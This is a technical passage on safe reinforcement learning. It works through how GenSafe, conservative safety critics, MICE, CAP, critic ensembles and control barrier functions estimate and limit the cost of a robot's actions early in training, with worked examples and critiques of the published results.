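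The updates also produce high estimates from very little data. With the published settings, one successful recovery in a cell gives an estimated probability of 0.7 from the new data alone, and five successes give 0.94. But at 95 per cent confidence, five successes in five attempts rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent.

### How GenSafe builds its model

GenSafe keeps the idea of a map but uses no simulator or corrective controller. It learns only from data the robot records during training, and Zhou and colleagues present it as an addition to existing algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian. In the first epoch, the robot drives without a filter. GenSafe then builds a small cost model from this first batch of data and, from the second epoch on, checks each action against the model before the robot carries it out.

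To merge states, the program first scales all inputs to the same range and applies t-SNE, a technique for drawing complicated data on a plane. t-SNE converts the distances between states into probabilities that two states are neighbours, then arranges points on the plane to reproduce these probabilities as closely as possible. t-SNE gives positions only for the states in the batch, and the robot will soon be in other states, so the program trains a neural network to predict a state's position on the plane from its full list of inputs.

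Next, the program divides the plane into regions with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes points as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A regular grid would place many cells where there are no data. Each state becomes a single number, the index of its cluster. Zhou and colleagues used 100 clusters in the case they describe in detail, a button-pressing task with 76 inputs.

On that task, t-SNE placed unsafe states mostly near other unsafe states. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that merged states have similar costs, but it is fairly weak support. A robot inside a hazard is usually still inside it one step later, with nearly the same inputs, so t-SNE would place those two steps close together even if it captured nothing general about hazards. With 100 clusters and 20 episodes, a cluster could be just a stretch of one episode. A test on new episodes, with the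 hazards in new places, would show whether the clusters separate safe from unsafe states that the program has never seen.

Another concern is how GenSafe measures similarity between states. It uses the ordinary distance between inputs, so a reading that locates the goal counts as much as one that locates a hazard. Two states that differ only in the distance to one nearby hazard can therefore end up in the same cluster. In the quadcopter work, distances depended instead on how a recovery unfolded and whether it succeeded.

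Actions are simpler because the robots in these tests have only two or three inputs. The program divides each input into equal intervals, so three intervals for each wheel of our robot give nine cells.

For each pair of cluster and action cell, the program estimates the cost as the average of the recorded costs, or uses a default value Δ if there are no records. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting Δ to about half the highest possible cost of a step, which is 0.5 for the robot. The program estimates the probability of moving to another cluster as the share of recorded steps that led there, and without records it treats every cluster as equally likely. It estimates the reduced policy, which gives the probability of each action cell in each cluster, from counts in the same way.

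The program uses only the latest epoch's data for the reduced policy, because the real policy keeps changing, but it uses all stored data for costs and movements. Zhou and colleagues justify using the older data on the grounds that an action's cost and effect do not depend on the policy. This is true of a full state but only approximately true of a cluster. If an early policy often entered a cluster at states close to a hazard, and the current policy enters it further away, the old records make the cluster look more dangerous than it is now. The opposite change would make it look safer than it is.

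Finally, the program computes the discounted future cost of each cluster. It starts with zeros and repeats Bellman updates until the values stop changing. With 100 clusters, it can run hundreds of passes, so information about a hazard reaches all earlier clusters in one computation. A neural critic spreads this information slowly through bootstrapping. The remaining errors come from the data and from merging.

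### Five samples

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the counting with five samples, three clusters and two action cells, and leave the costs as symbols. Suppose the costs are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

| Sample | Cluster | Action | Cost | Next cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

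In cluster 1, the robot took action 1 twice, at an average cost of 0.5, and moved once to cluster 1 and once to cluster 2. In cluster 2 it took each action once. In cluster 3 it took only action 2. If all five samples come from the latest epoch, the future costs satisfy

V₁ = 0.5 + 0.9 (0.5 V₁ + 0.5 V₂),

V₂ = 0.5 (0 + 0.9 V₂) + 0.5 (1 + 0.9 V₃),

V₃ = 0 + 0.9 V₁.

The solution is V₁ = 4.16, V₂ = 3.97 and V₃ = 3.74.

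GenSafe applies two limits to an action. The estimated immediate cost must be at most d_s, and the immediate cost plus the discounted future cost must be at most d. With d_s = 0.4 and d = 4, the six combinations come out as follows:

| Cluster | Action | Immediate cost | Total cost | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.16 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 (default) | 4.06 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.57 | yes |
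| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.37 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 (default) | 4.06 | no |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3.74 | yes |

If the agent proposes action 2 in cluster 2, the filter replaces it with action 1. The only evidence that action 1 is safe is a single step without a violation, which at 95 per cent confidence rules out only violation rates above 95 per cent.

The filter then influences its own forecasts, because the program counts the corrected actions when it next estimates the policy. Suppose the filter replaces action 2 every time, and the new data do not change the estimated costs and movements. The reduced policy in cluster 2 now always chooses action 1, which led back to cluster 2 at no cost, so V₂ falls from 3.97 to zero. The program predicts that the robot can stay in cluster 2 safely forever. In practice this prediction would soon be tested against new records, but the robot has to take action 1 to obtain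 them.

In cluster 1, neither action satisfies the limits. GenSafe's rule is to pick the closest action that does, so it has no solution here, and the published algorithm has no separate step for this case. An engineer has to decide what the robot should do. A common approach is to penalise violations in the search and accept the candidate with the lowest penalty. Both actions exceed the immediate limit equally, but action 2 exceeds the total limit by less, so with a heavy enough penalty the search would choose action 2. The robot has never tried action 2 in cluster 1, and the action's lower total comes entirely from default values.

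This would not be rare for the wheeled robot, since a robot exactly at the limit of 25 spends 500 steps per epoch inside hazards. When the robot is in the middle of a hazard, it will still be there at the next step whatever it does. Every action in such a cluster therefore has an estimated cost close to 1, and none passes. Stopping there would be the worst choice because the robot would stay in the hazard, so it needs a rule that gets it out rather than a simple emergency stop.

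### Correcting an action

When some actions pass, the filter changes the proposed action as little as possible. Suppose each wheel's force ranges from −1 to 1, divided into three intervals, and the agent proposes 0.9 on both wheels. If the cell for full speed ahead fails and the cell for a strong left wheel and a weak right wheel passes, the corrected action is 0.9 on the left and 0.33 on the right, so the robot turns. This action lies on the permitted cell's border with the forbidden one, although the cell's average cost comes from actions throughout it.

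Zhou and colleagues find the corrected action with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of candidate actions in search of the best one. They name computation as a major limitation of GenSafe, since the program has to rebuild the model and repeat this search at every step. They suggest reformulating the limits so that faster gradient-based methods can work. A simpler method is possible with a regular grid of actions. The limits have the same outcome everywhere in a cell, so a program can compute the nearest point to the original action in each permitted cell and take the closest. This is exact, and it takes very little time for nine cells or even 100. It also shows immediately when no action meets the limits.

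Rebuilding the model is harder to speed up, because the computation t-SNE needs rises steeply with the number of states. Zhou and colleagues rebuild the model only every few epochs, discard the oldest data when the store is full, and run t-SNE on a random subset.

The two thresholds largely determine what the filter does. Zhou and colleagues advise setting d_s to d divided by the number of steps over which the cost matters, and keeping d_s below Δ. For the wheeled robot, d_s is 25 divided by 1,000, or 0.025, far below the default of 0.5. The filter therefore rejects every action the robot has not yet tried in the current cluster. It also rejects an action with even one unsafe record until that action has at least 39 safe ones.

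Zhou and colleagues also recommend having roughly as many action cells as clusters. With 100 of each, the first batch provides an average of two records for each of the 10,000 combinations. Early in training, the immediate limit therefore amounts to a rule that the agent may repeat only what has been harmless in a similar situation. This caution is sensible, but it has little to do with accurate cost estimates.

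For a robot with momentum, safety depends mostly on the second limit, the one on predicted future cost. One step barely changes the robot's position, so just outside a hazard almost every action has an immediate cost of zero, and only the predicted future cost can show that the robot is about to drive in. But that prediction is the part of a reduced model most affected by accumulated error. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors build up over long horizons, so they correct single actions rather than change the policy. This avoids planning a whole policy with the model, but the future-cost term still depends on long-range prediction.

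The filter also compares the predicted total directly with d, so an error that is the same in every state could make the filter reject or accept nearly everything. Such an error hardly affects PPO-Lagrangian's policy update.

### The tests

Zhou and colleagues tested GenSafe on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, consisting of two circle tasks, two button tasks, two velocity tasks, one goal task and one push task. They added it to four algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, CUP and WCSAC, and compared each with its original version over five random seeds. FOCOPS and CUP also limit how far the policy moves at each update, and WCSAC is a version of soft actor-critic that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. The main measure was the average number of violations per epoch over the first 30 epochs, each 20,000 steps long.

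GenSafe lowered this number in all 32 comparisons. The comparisons share tasks and settings, so they are not independent, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. The reduction was smaller on harder tasks such as pushing a box.

The results appear as bar charts, so the figures here are rough. The 11 methods compared, including plain PPO, had about 80 to 180 violations per epoch on the goal task, about 60 to 140 on the easier button task, and about 30 to 90 on the push task. These ranges span the best and worst of all methods, so GenSafe can't have removed much more than half of any algorithm's violations on the goal and button tasks, and it probably removed less. On the circle tasks, the charts run from zero to about 300 or 400, so the reductions there could be larger.

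It is unclear how these figures relate to other results on the same benchmark. If a violation is one unsafe step, 180 per epoch is 0.9 per cent of all steps, well within the 2.5 per cent that the usual limit of 25 permits. But in Ji and colleagues' goal task, plain PPO finished with a cost of 58.9 per episode, or about 1,180 unsafe steps in 20 episodes. The task settings or the way of counting must differ, so comparing versions with and without GenSafe is more informative than the absolute numbers.

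The average also includes the unprotected first epoch. If the untrained policy takes 1,200 unsafe steps in that epoch, as in the earlier example, they add 40 to a 30-epoch average. GenSafe can't reduce these steps, and for a physical robot they may be the most damaging ones.

To test whether the reduced model caused the improvement, Zhou and colleagues kept the filter on PPO-Lagrangian but replaced the model with a simple neural network that estimates cost. This version was only slightly safer than PPO-Lagrangian without a filter. Safe Exploration, an older filter that predicts cost with a linear model, also did worse than GenSafe. The original version of Safe Exploration learns from data collected before training, so Zhou and colleagues changed it to learn during training for a fair comparison.

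The filter acts at full strength from the second epoch, while PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier λ is still small. This gives the filter an advantage that has nothing to do with accuracy. The version with the neural network is important evidence that this advantage isn't the whole explanation, because otherwise that version should have been much safer too.

But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of good estimates from the effect of caution. With the recommended settings, the reduced model rejects every untried combination of cluster and action, whereas a neural network has no default for unfamiliar situations and may well predict a low cost. Most of GenSafe's benefit may therefore come from refusing unfamiliar actions. Setting Δ below d_s, so that untried actions can pass, would help show how much of the benefit remains. Comparing predicted with actual costs in new episodes would test the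 estimates more directly.

The versions with GenSafe reached final rewards similar to the originals', but more slowly. Zhou and colleagues attribute the delay to restricted exploration, and note that a lower Δ and higher limits would speed up learning but cause more violations. They leave this balance to manual tuning based on knowledge of the task, which somewhat weakens the claim that GenSafe needs no prior knowledge.

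### Switching the filter off

More data can keep improving a neural critic but does not remove the abstraction error. Zhou and colleagues therefore switch the filter off when the cost critic's loss falls below a threshold, and on again if the loss rises above a second, higher threshold. The gap between the thresholds prevents constant switching.

A low loss is weak evidence that the critic is accurate, and it could be especially misleading here because the filter changes the data. A filter that works well keeps the robot out of hazards, so most recorded costs are zero, and a critic that predicts almost no cost anywhere has a low loss. The program would then remove the protection because the data contain few violations, even though the filter may be why there are so few.

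The policy may not be ready to run without the filter either. When the filter replaces a dangerous action, the robot records the replacement action's cost, so the agent doesn't experience the consequences of the action it proposed. PPO's update also assumes that the policy chose the recorded actions, and frequent corrections break this assumption. An agent could keep proposing to drive through hazards for many epochs without harm, then drive through them as soon as the filter is off.

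Zhou and colleagues mention the observed average cost and the number of completed epochs as alternative triggers. The average cost has the same weakness while the filter is on, because it measures the policy and the filter together. An engineer could instead count how often the filter changes an action. If it still intervenes in a tenth of all steps, the policy depends on it, regardless of the critic's loss. A low intervention rate is necessary but not sufficient, because the filter also misses dangerous actions in clusters where the average cost is low. Running a few episodes without the filter would measure the policy's own cost, but on a physical robot those episodes carry the risk the filter was meant to prevent.

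## Cost estimates that err on the side of caution

GenSafe simplifies the problem so that a small batch of data is enough. Other methods keep all 72 of the robot's inputs and raise the cost estimate wherever it may be unreliable. Confidence-bound algorithms use visit counts to decide where to raise it. A neural method needs another way to detect where data are scarce, and its safety early in training depends on how reliable that detection is.

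### A critic trained to overestimate failure

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. In their tasks, the only safety signal is 1 for a failure, such as a walking robot's fall, and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode, so the expected cost of an episode is its probability of failure. The constraint keeps this probability below a limit χ.

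The critic Q_C is trained to minimise

α (E_data[Q_C(s, a)] − E_policy[Q_C(s, a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q_C(s, a) − target)²].

The last term is the usual bootstrapped fit. Both averages in the bracket use states from the replay buffer, but the first uses the recorded actions and the second samples actions from the current policy. Minimising the bracket lowers the cost estimates for recorded actions and raises them for the actions the policy would take now. The weight α sets how strong this effect is. Bharadhwaj and colleagues obtained the formula by reversing a sign in conservative Q-learning, a method for offline data that deliberately underestimates reward.

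If the critic could set each value separately, the minimum would be at

Q_C(s, a) = target + α (π(a|s) / b(a|s) − 1),

where π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of the action and b(a|s) is the action's share of the stored data for that state. Take α = 0.5, the published setting. If the policy now chooses an action half the time, but it makes up only 5 per cent of the data, the formula adds 4.5 to its estimate. The estimate then reaches 1, the highest value the algorithm allows. If the policy has moved only from 50 to 60 per cent, the formula adds 0.1.

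The correction therefore depends on how far the policy has moved from the data, not on how much data there is. After the first batch, the policy is still the one that produced the data, so the ratio is 1 and the correction is zero, even though data are scarcest then. In most states, a real network is trained on only one recorded action, so it may raise the estimates for the other actions somewhat, but these adjustments tend to cancel across similar states. The correction also does not depend on whether the policy has moved towards danger or away from it. If the robot starts to turn away from hazards more often, the formula raises the estimated danger of turning.

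*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) later applied a more selective version to offline data. It raises the average estimate to a set minimum only for actions that are known to be unsafe or are missing from the data.

### Choosing the least dangerous of 100 actions

The critic also screens actions before the robot carries them out. The policy proposes an action, and the program accepts it if Q_C is at most

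(1 − γ)(χ − F),

where F is the failure rate in the previous epoch. Otherwise the policy proposes another. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. In the first epoch the algorithm sets F equal to χ, so the threshold is zero, and whenever the failure rate exceeds χ the threshold is negative. A critic that predicts even a tiny probability of failure for every action then rejects them all.

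For this reason, the program stops after 100 proposals and takes the one with the lowest cost estimate. This brings back the selection bias that the conservative critic is meant to prevent. If 100 actions are equally dangerous and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal, the lowest estimate is too low by 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average. The errors for similar actions in one state are usually correlated, which reduces the bias. In the first epoch, however, the critic has random weights, so the choice among the 100 is arbitrary.

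Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit the KL divergence between successive policies to δ and prove that, with high probability, the new policy's failure probability is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

This is CPO's bound with two added terms: the sampling error in the measured failure rate, ζ, which weakens it, and the average overestimate of the cost advantage, Δ, which strengthens it. To keep the bound below χ in the worst case, the proof requires Δ to exceed 2√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ), which is 28 at the experiments' settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. But an advantage is the difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and Δ cannot exceed 2. The proof therefore explains why overestimation helps but gives no guarantee for the algorithm used in the experiments.

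They tested it on five simulated tasks with four random seeds each. In two, a robot crosses a maze with traps, in two, an arm pushes a block, and in the last, a four-legged robot walks. Its failure rate was up to 50 per cent lower than that of earlier methods, and its reward was similar or better. CPO eventually came close to zero failures too, but took much longer.

Even with χ set to zero, there were "quite a few failures" at the start, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's errors. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. That would cover the wheeled robot's first 12 epochs, when it most needs protection.

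It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from overestimation. Values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for α gave nearly the same performance, which is surprising if the size of the overestimate matters. Choosing the best of 100 actions might have reduced failures even with an ordinary critic. A run with α = 0 and the same screening would separate the two effects.

### A memory of unsafe states

MICE, which Gao and colleagues proposed to counter underestimated costs, raises the cost estimate near unsafe states that the previous policy visited. It keeps these states in memory, first multiplying each one by a fixed matrix of random numbers. This random projection describes each state with fewer numbers while roughly preserving the distances between states. In their tests, it saved computing time without making the agent less safe.

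For each new state, the program finds the ten nearest states in memory and computes an intrinsic cost,

c_I = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) ),

where l is the distance to a remembered state, ξ is 0.001 and the sum runs over the ten neighbours. The sum is a pseudo-count, a rough number of earlier visits to danger near this state. If all ten neighbours coincide with the new state, c_I is 3.16. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. The program then rescales these values and trains the cost critic towards

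c + βc_I + γQ_C(s′, a′),

where c is the ordinary cost and the factor β sets the weight of the memory.

As in GenSafe, the distance weights all inputs equally. Suppose 16 of the robot's readings locate the goal, and each differs by 0.25 from its value in a remembered state. The distance is then at least 1 even if the robot is in the same position relative to the hazard, and the warning is almost gone.

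The intrinsic cost measures resemblance to past violations, not a lack of data. In a part of the floor that the robot has never visited, nothing in memory is close, so the ordinary critic's estimate doesn't change. GenSafe, by contrast, treats unfamiliar states as dangerous by default. MICE's memory is also empty until something unsafe happens, so it can't prevent any violations in the first batch. If the program refills the memory only from the latest policy, one epoch without violations empties it again.

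Gao and colleagues adjust β to avoid too much caution. After the n-th update, the new factor is

β′ = max{ γⁿ (β − αe / c_I), 0 },

where e is the critic's estimate minus the true cost value, and α is here the learning rate. Underestimated costs raise β, and overestimated costs lower it. The program does not know the true value, so it substitutes the discounted costs recorded under the current policy, which are scarce and noisy at the start.

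The factor γⁿ makes the memory's influence fade. If e stays at zero and γ is 0.99, β falls below half its initial value after about 12 updates and below 1 per cent after about 30. Those 30 updates would take 600,000 steps if each were an epoch of 20,000 steps. Underestimated costs can raise β again, but by less and less. MICE is thus designed to reach an accurate estimate eventually, with extra caution only for a limited time.

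According to the convergence theorem, this fading is also why the estimates approach the correct values, since the intrinsic cost eventually disappears. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, and unlimited visits to each pair. None of this is true of a neural critic in its first epochs.

A second theorem gives a bound equal to CPO's bound minus the expected discounted total of the intrinsic costs. In the earlier example, CPO's bound allowed an excess of about 140. If βc_I is at most 1 per step, the intrinsic costs lower this by at most 100, so the guarantee is still too weak to be useful.

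### What MICE achieved

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four Safety Gym tasks, in which the Point and Car robots reach goals or drive in circles, and on four speed-limit tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained for 10 million steps per run, using six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. They added MICE to CPO and PID Lagrangian, and each combination kept to the limit better than the original algorithm, with similar or higher reward. On the speed-limit tasks, the average cost stayed below the limit throughout training. MICE was also safer than CPO on two harder button-pressing tasks.

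The speed-limit results are weak evidence about early safety because an untrained robot moves too slowly to break the limit. The goal tasks are more relevant because an untrained robot can still drift into a hazard. Gao and colleagues describe the plotted costs as discounted. If they are, a cost limit of 25 would let a robot spend a quarter of its time in hazards, ten times as much as the usual limit allows, but the curves may show undiscounted costs.

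The critics' estimates were close to the true values and clearly higher than those of the original algorithms. The memory also worked better than the constant increases described earlier, which contain no information about where the hazards are. Using more neighbours made the policy safer but took more computation, and ten was the compromise.

### A penalty for uncertain predictions

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) presents CAP, a method in which the agent plans inside a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. The agent therefore needs less real experience, but a plan that is safe in the model may be unsafe in reality. To account for this, CAP adds a penalty κu(s, a) to each predicted cost, where u measures the model's uncertainty and κ is a weight.

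With a finite number of states S and actions A, a count gives a valid u:

u(s, a) = √( S ln(4KSA/δ) / 8n ).

Here n is the number of visits to the state and action, K is the number of training episodes and δ is the accepted probability of failure. If κ is large enough to cover the effect of a wrong prediction on all later costs, every policy that satisfies the penalised constraint is safe in the real environment with probability at least 1 − δ.

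Ma and colleagues concede that this penalty can be so large that no policy passes, and their first experiment confirms it. The agent moves on a grid of 64 squares with four actions, and training has 30 rounds of 500 steps. For δ = 0.05, u is 10.3/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken a given action in a given square. The error that u bounds is a distance between probabilities and can never exceed 1, so the formula is uninformative until n reaches about 107. The 15,000 training steps provide an average of 59 visits for each action in each square.

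In practice they use κ/√n and adjust κ after each round or episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + η(J_C − d)),

where J_C is the cost just measured and η is a learning rate. This is the same rule that PPO-Lagrangian uses for its multiplier, so it also reacts late. It is indirect as well, because κ rises after any excess cost, whether or not the model was uncertain about the actions that caused it.

Across 100 random grids, the version without a penalty averaged 10.2 unsafe policies out of 30, and a fixed κ of 0.1 averaged 0.7. Ma and colleagues report none with the adaptive κ. But elsewhere they explain an unusually high first-round reward by saying that the first policy may violate the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero.

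For robots, they replaced the grid with neural models. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the speed limit was half the average speed of an unconstrained expert. In Car-Racing, the agent sees only an overhead image of the track, and the car must never skid. The table gives the reward at the end of training and the number of episodes with a violation.

| Weight κ | HalfCheetah reward | Violating episodes out of 100 | Car-Racing reward | Violating episodes out of 200 |
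|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 80 | 26.9 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 70 | 35.4 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 0 | 6.2 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 0 | 1.0 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93 |

On HalfCheetah, the adaptive version nearly eliminated violations. PPO-Lagrangian needed 1,000 episodes to reach a similar reward, and 108 of them violated the limit. PPO-Lagrangian had no violations in its first 100 episodes because it had not yet learned to run, so the fairest comparison is between agents that run equally well. On that comparison, the learned model helped considerably. A fixed κ of 1 was even safer but earned three quarters of the reward. An engineer would also have to find that value by trial and error.

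On Car-Racing, nearly half of the episodes contained a skid. With a limit of zero, some early violations are unavoidable, since the car's first random actions make it skid and the model has to learn from them. The measured cost can never be below zero, so the adjustment rule can raise κ but never lower it.

### How too much caution stops learning

An overestimate of cost lasts longer than an underestimate. Suppose the critic predicts no cost for a route through a hazard. The robot takes the route, and the next batch contains the crossing, so the critic can correct its error. Now suppose the discounted budget is 2.5 and the critic predicts a cost of 3 for a safe route. If the program rejects every action above the budget, the robot never takes the route and never collects the data that would lower the estimate.

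Gao and colleagues see an advantage in overestimating costs, because an agent that avoids an action with an inflated cost spreads little of the error to other states. But avoiding the action also leaves the error uncorrected. Penalizing the action in the policy update is less final than rejecting it, since a stochastic policy will still try the action occasionally while its probability is falling.

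In several of these experiments, too much caution kept the agent from learning its task. With κ = 10, the HalfCheetah agent was perfectly safe but didn't learn to run. On Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian had 101 violating episodes after 200,000 steps and still had 101 after a million, because the agent had learned to keep the car stationary. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if α is too large, no action passes the screening and training halts. They added the limit of 100 proposals to prevent this, but acknowledge that it causes the agent to take actions early in training that break the conditions of their guarantee.

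More caution can lead to more violations. On Car-Racing, κ = 10 led to 52 violating episodes, compared with 30 for κ = 1. The way the planner chooses actions may explain this. It simulates 1,000 sequences of actions, and if fewer than 100 meet the limit, it keeps the 100 with the lowest penalised cost. When κ is very large, that cost consists mostly of uncertainty, so the planner ranks a familiar skid above an unfamiliar manoeuvre that might avoid skidding. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

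The agent needs a way to try uncertain actions without exceeding its cost limit. The confidence-bound algorithms do this by mixing an unproven policy with a safe baseline. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) notes that methods that reuse old data lack a principled way to combine cautious cost estimates with exploration under such a limit.

### Agreement between critics

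The most common substitute for a visit count is an ensemble, a group of critics trained from different random weights. If their estimates for an action differ widely, the program treats this as a sign of too little data and raises the cost estimate. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the average of the critics' estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation, after finding that the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic severely underestimated cost. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) does the same with offline data, even though this leaves fewer policies to choose from. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four estimates, which it describes as a heuristic.

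If the critics' errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four estimates would be too high by 1.03 standard deviations on average. This bias is as large as the one from choosing the action with the lowest estimate out of four, but in the opposite direction. However, critics trained on the same batch share many of their errors. Gao and colleagues used the higher of two cost critics with PID Lagrangian on the goal tasks and found that this reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two networks.

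Shared gaps in the data are more dangerous than shared noise. Suppose each critic trains on 20 episodes drawn at random, with replacement, from the robot's first 20. If only one episode contains a fast approach to a hazard, about 36 per cent of the selections will omit it, so the critics are likely to disagree about fast approaches. If no episode contains one, every critic has to extrapolate. Networks whose initial outputs are near zero may all predict a cost near zero, and the program would treat their agreement as evidence of safety.

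An ensemble is weaker still when every critic trains on the whole batch, because its members then differ only through the randomness of training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes this source of uncertainty from the uncertainty that comes from having collected one sample of data rather than another. The uncertainty from sampling is arguably the greater worry for a robot with 50 recorded hazard crossings.

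Recent evidence on ensembles is mixed. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for offline data, describes disagreement between ensemble members as a reliable sign of unfamiliar situations but notes that its scale varies between tasks. Ma and colleagues ran into this problem with CAP on Car-Racing, where they had to multiply the disagreement by 10,000 to make it comparable with the uncertainty measure they used for HalfCheetah.

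*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that when training fully determines the answer, all ensemble members converge on it and their disagreement vanishes, even if real uncertainty remains. When training leaves the answer open, the disagreement comes from the random initial weights. The estimated variance is then wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², where α is the scale of the initial weights and τ is the scale that would correctly express prior ignorance. If the initial weights are ten times too small, the variance is 100 times too small. A constant factor leaves the ranking of states correct, so a well-tuned weight on the uncertainty term could compensate for it, but the agent lacks the data to tune that weight at the start.

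Disagreement may not even rank errors correctly far from the data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement ranked the prediction errors of learned models. The correlation was 0.678 for behaviour similar to the training data, but only 0.027 for random behaviour, which was unlike that data. The wheeled robot's first batch consists of random behaviour, so random behaviour is familiar at first. The problem would arise as the policy moves away from that batch and the program relies on the critics' disagreement to detect the change.

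Disagreement can also stay low for other reasons. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), an agent loses reward when an ensemble's variance exceeds a threshold set on expert data. For one class of policies, the variance often stayed below the threshold, so the agent received almost the same positive reward whatever it did. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a study of simulated driving, notes that models that predict only what the car observes may agree completely even when another vehicle is hidden.

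The opposite error occurs when a program measures predicted noise instead of disagreement between models. On HalfCheetah, CAP's u is the largest spread that any of its five models predicts for the next state. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that where noise varies between states, such a measure mixes lack of knowledge with randomness that more data cannot remove. A robot would keep avoiding a slippery patch that it had already modeled well. If all five models predicted little spread but were wrong about a hazard, they would add almost no penalty.

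Bharadhwaj and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for the start of training. One of their baselines, which used an ensemble of 20 safety critics, eventually reached almost zero failures, but their conservative critic reached that level much earlier. The baseline was adapted from a method with a different purpose, so the result may not apply to every ensemble.

An engineer can check an ensemble by comparing its upper estimates with the costs of episodes that none of the critics trained on. *UNIQ* uses conformal calibration, which sets a safety margin from errors on data held back from training. With standard conformal calibration, a 95 per cent margin from 20 held-back episodes is the largest error among them. Those episodes would take up the robot's entire first batch, and the margin is valid only for the policy that produced them.

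## Prior knowledge of the dynamics

A program that has a model of how a robot moves and the locations of the hazards can calculate whether an action leads into one. This requires no data on past costs, so the program can check actions from the first step, when a cost critic still has random weights. GenSafe's filter, by contrast, leaves the first epoch unprotected because it has to learn its cost model from that epoch.

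A model of movement is also less affected by the shortage of unsafe examples. The wheeled robot accelerates and turns inside a hazard exactly as it does on open floor, so all 20,000 steps of the first batch help fit the model, whereas a cost critic has only about 50 hazard crossings to learn from. The advantage disappears if the hazard changes how the robot moves, as a patch of ice would.

### Braking before a wall

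Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its engineers know that hard braking slows it by between 4 and 6 m/s². A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 12.5 metres in the worst case of 4 m/s². The agent can therefore drive freely until the car is 12.5 metres from the wall, provided a program then takes over and brakes hard. If tests show that the deceleration is 5 m/s², the stopping distance falls to 10 metres and the agent can drive freely for another 2.5 metres.

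If the true deceleration is only 3 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop. A car that starts to brake 12.5 metres from the wall hits it at 5 m/s. The guarantee fails, but braking still removes three quarters of the car's kinetic energy. Relying on a wrong model can still reduce the harm, but the engineers cannot know in advance by how much.

### Control barrier functions

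A control barrier function extends this calculation to every action. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in a set of safe states and negative outside it. The system never leaves the set if every action satisfies

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α) h(s_t), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

With α = 0.1, h may lose at most a tenth of its value per step, so it can approach zero but never become negative. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) note in their survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* that forbidding any decrease in h would be too restrictive. For example, the car could never approach the wall.

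A suitable h for the car is its distance x from the wall minus its worst-case braking distance, or x − v²/8. In continuous time, the condition is that h falls no faster than κh per second, for a constant κ. This limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ 4 (κh/v − 1).

If κ = 1 and the car is moving at 10 m/s, it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² when it is 30 metres from the wall, where h is 17.5. At 20 metres, h is 7.5 and the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more. At 12.5 metres, h is zero and it must brake at 4 m/s².

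A safety filter applies this limit to each action the agent proposes. If the agent proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the filter allows it at 30 metres but replaces it with gentle braking at 20 metres. In general, the filter selects the permitted action closest to the proposed one. When actions affect the motion linearly, the barrier condition is also linear in the action, and finding the closest permitted action becomes a quadratic program, which computers can solve in real time.

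Finding a good h is harder. Suppose an engineer used the distance x alone as h, with α = 0.5 and ten steps per second. At 10 m/s the car covers about a metre per step whatever action it takes, so the condition holds until the car is 2 metres from the wall, which is far too late to stop. Guerrier and colleagues write that designing a barrier function often requires a lot of domain knowledge, and that designers do not know the size of the largest safe set in advance. If the chosen set is too small, the filter keeps the agent out of states that are both safe and useful.

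### A rough physical model

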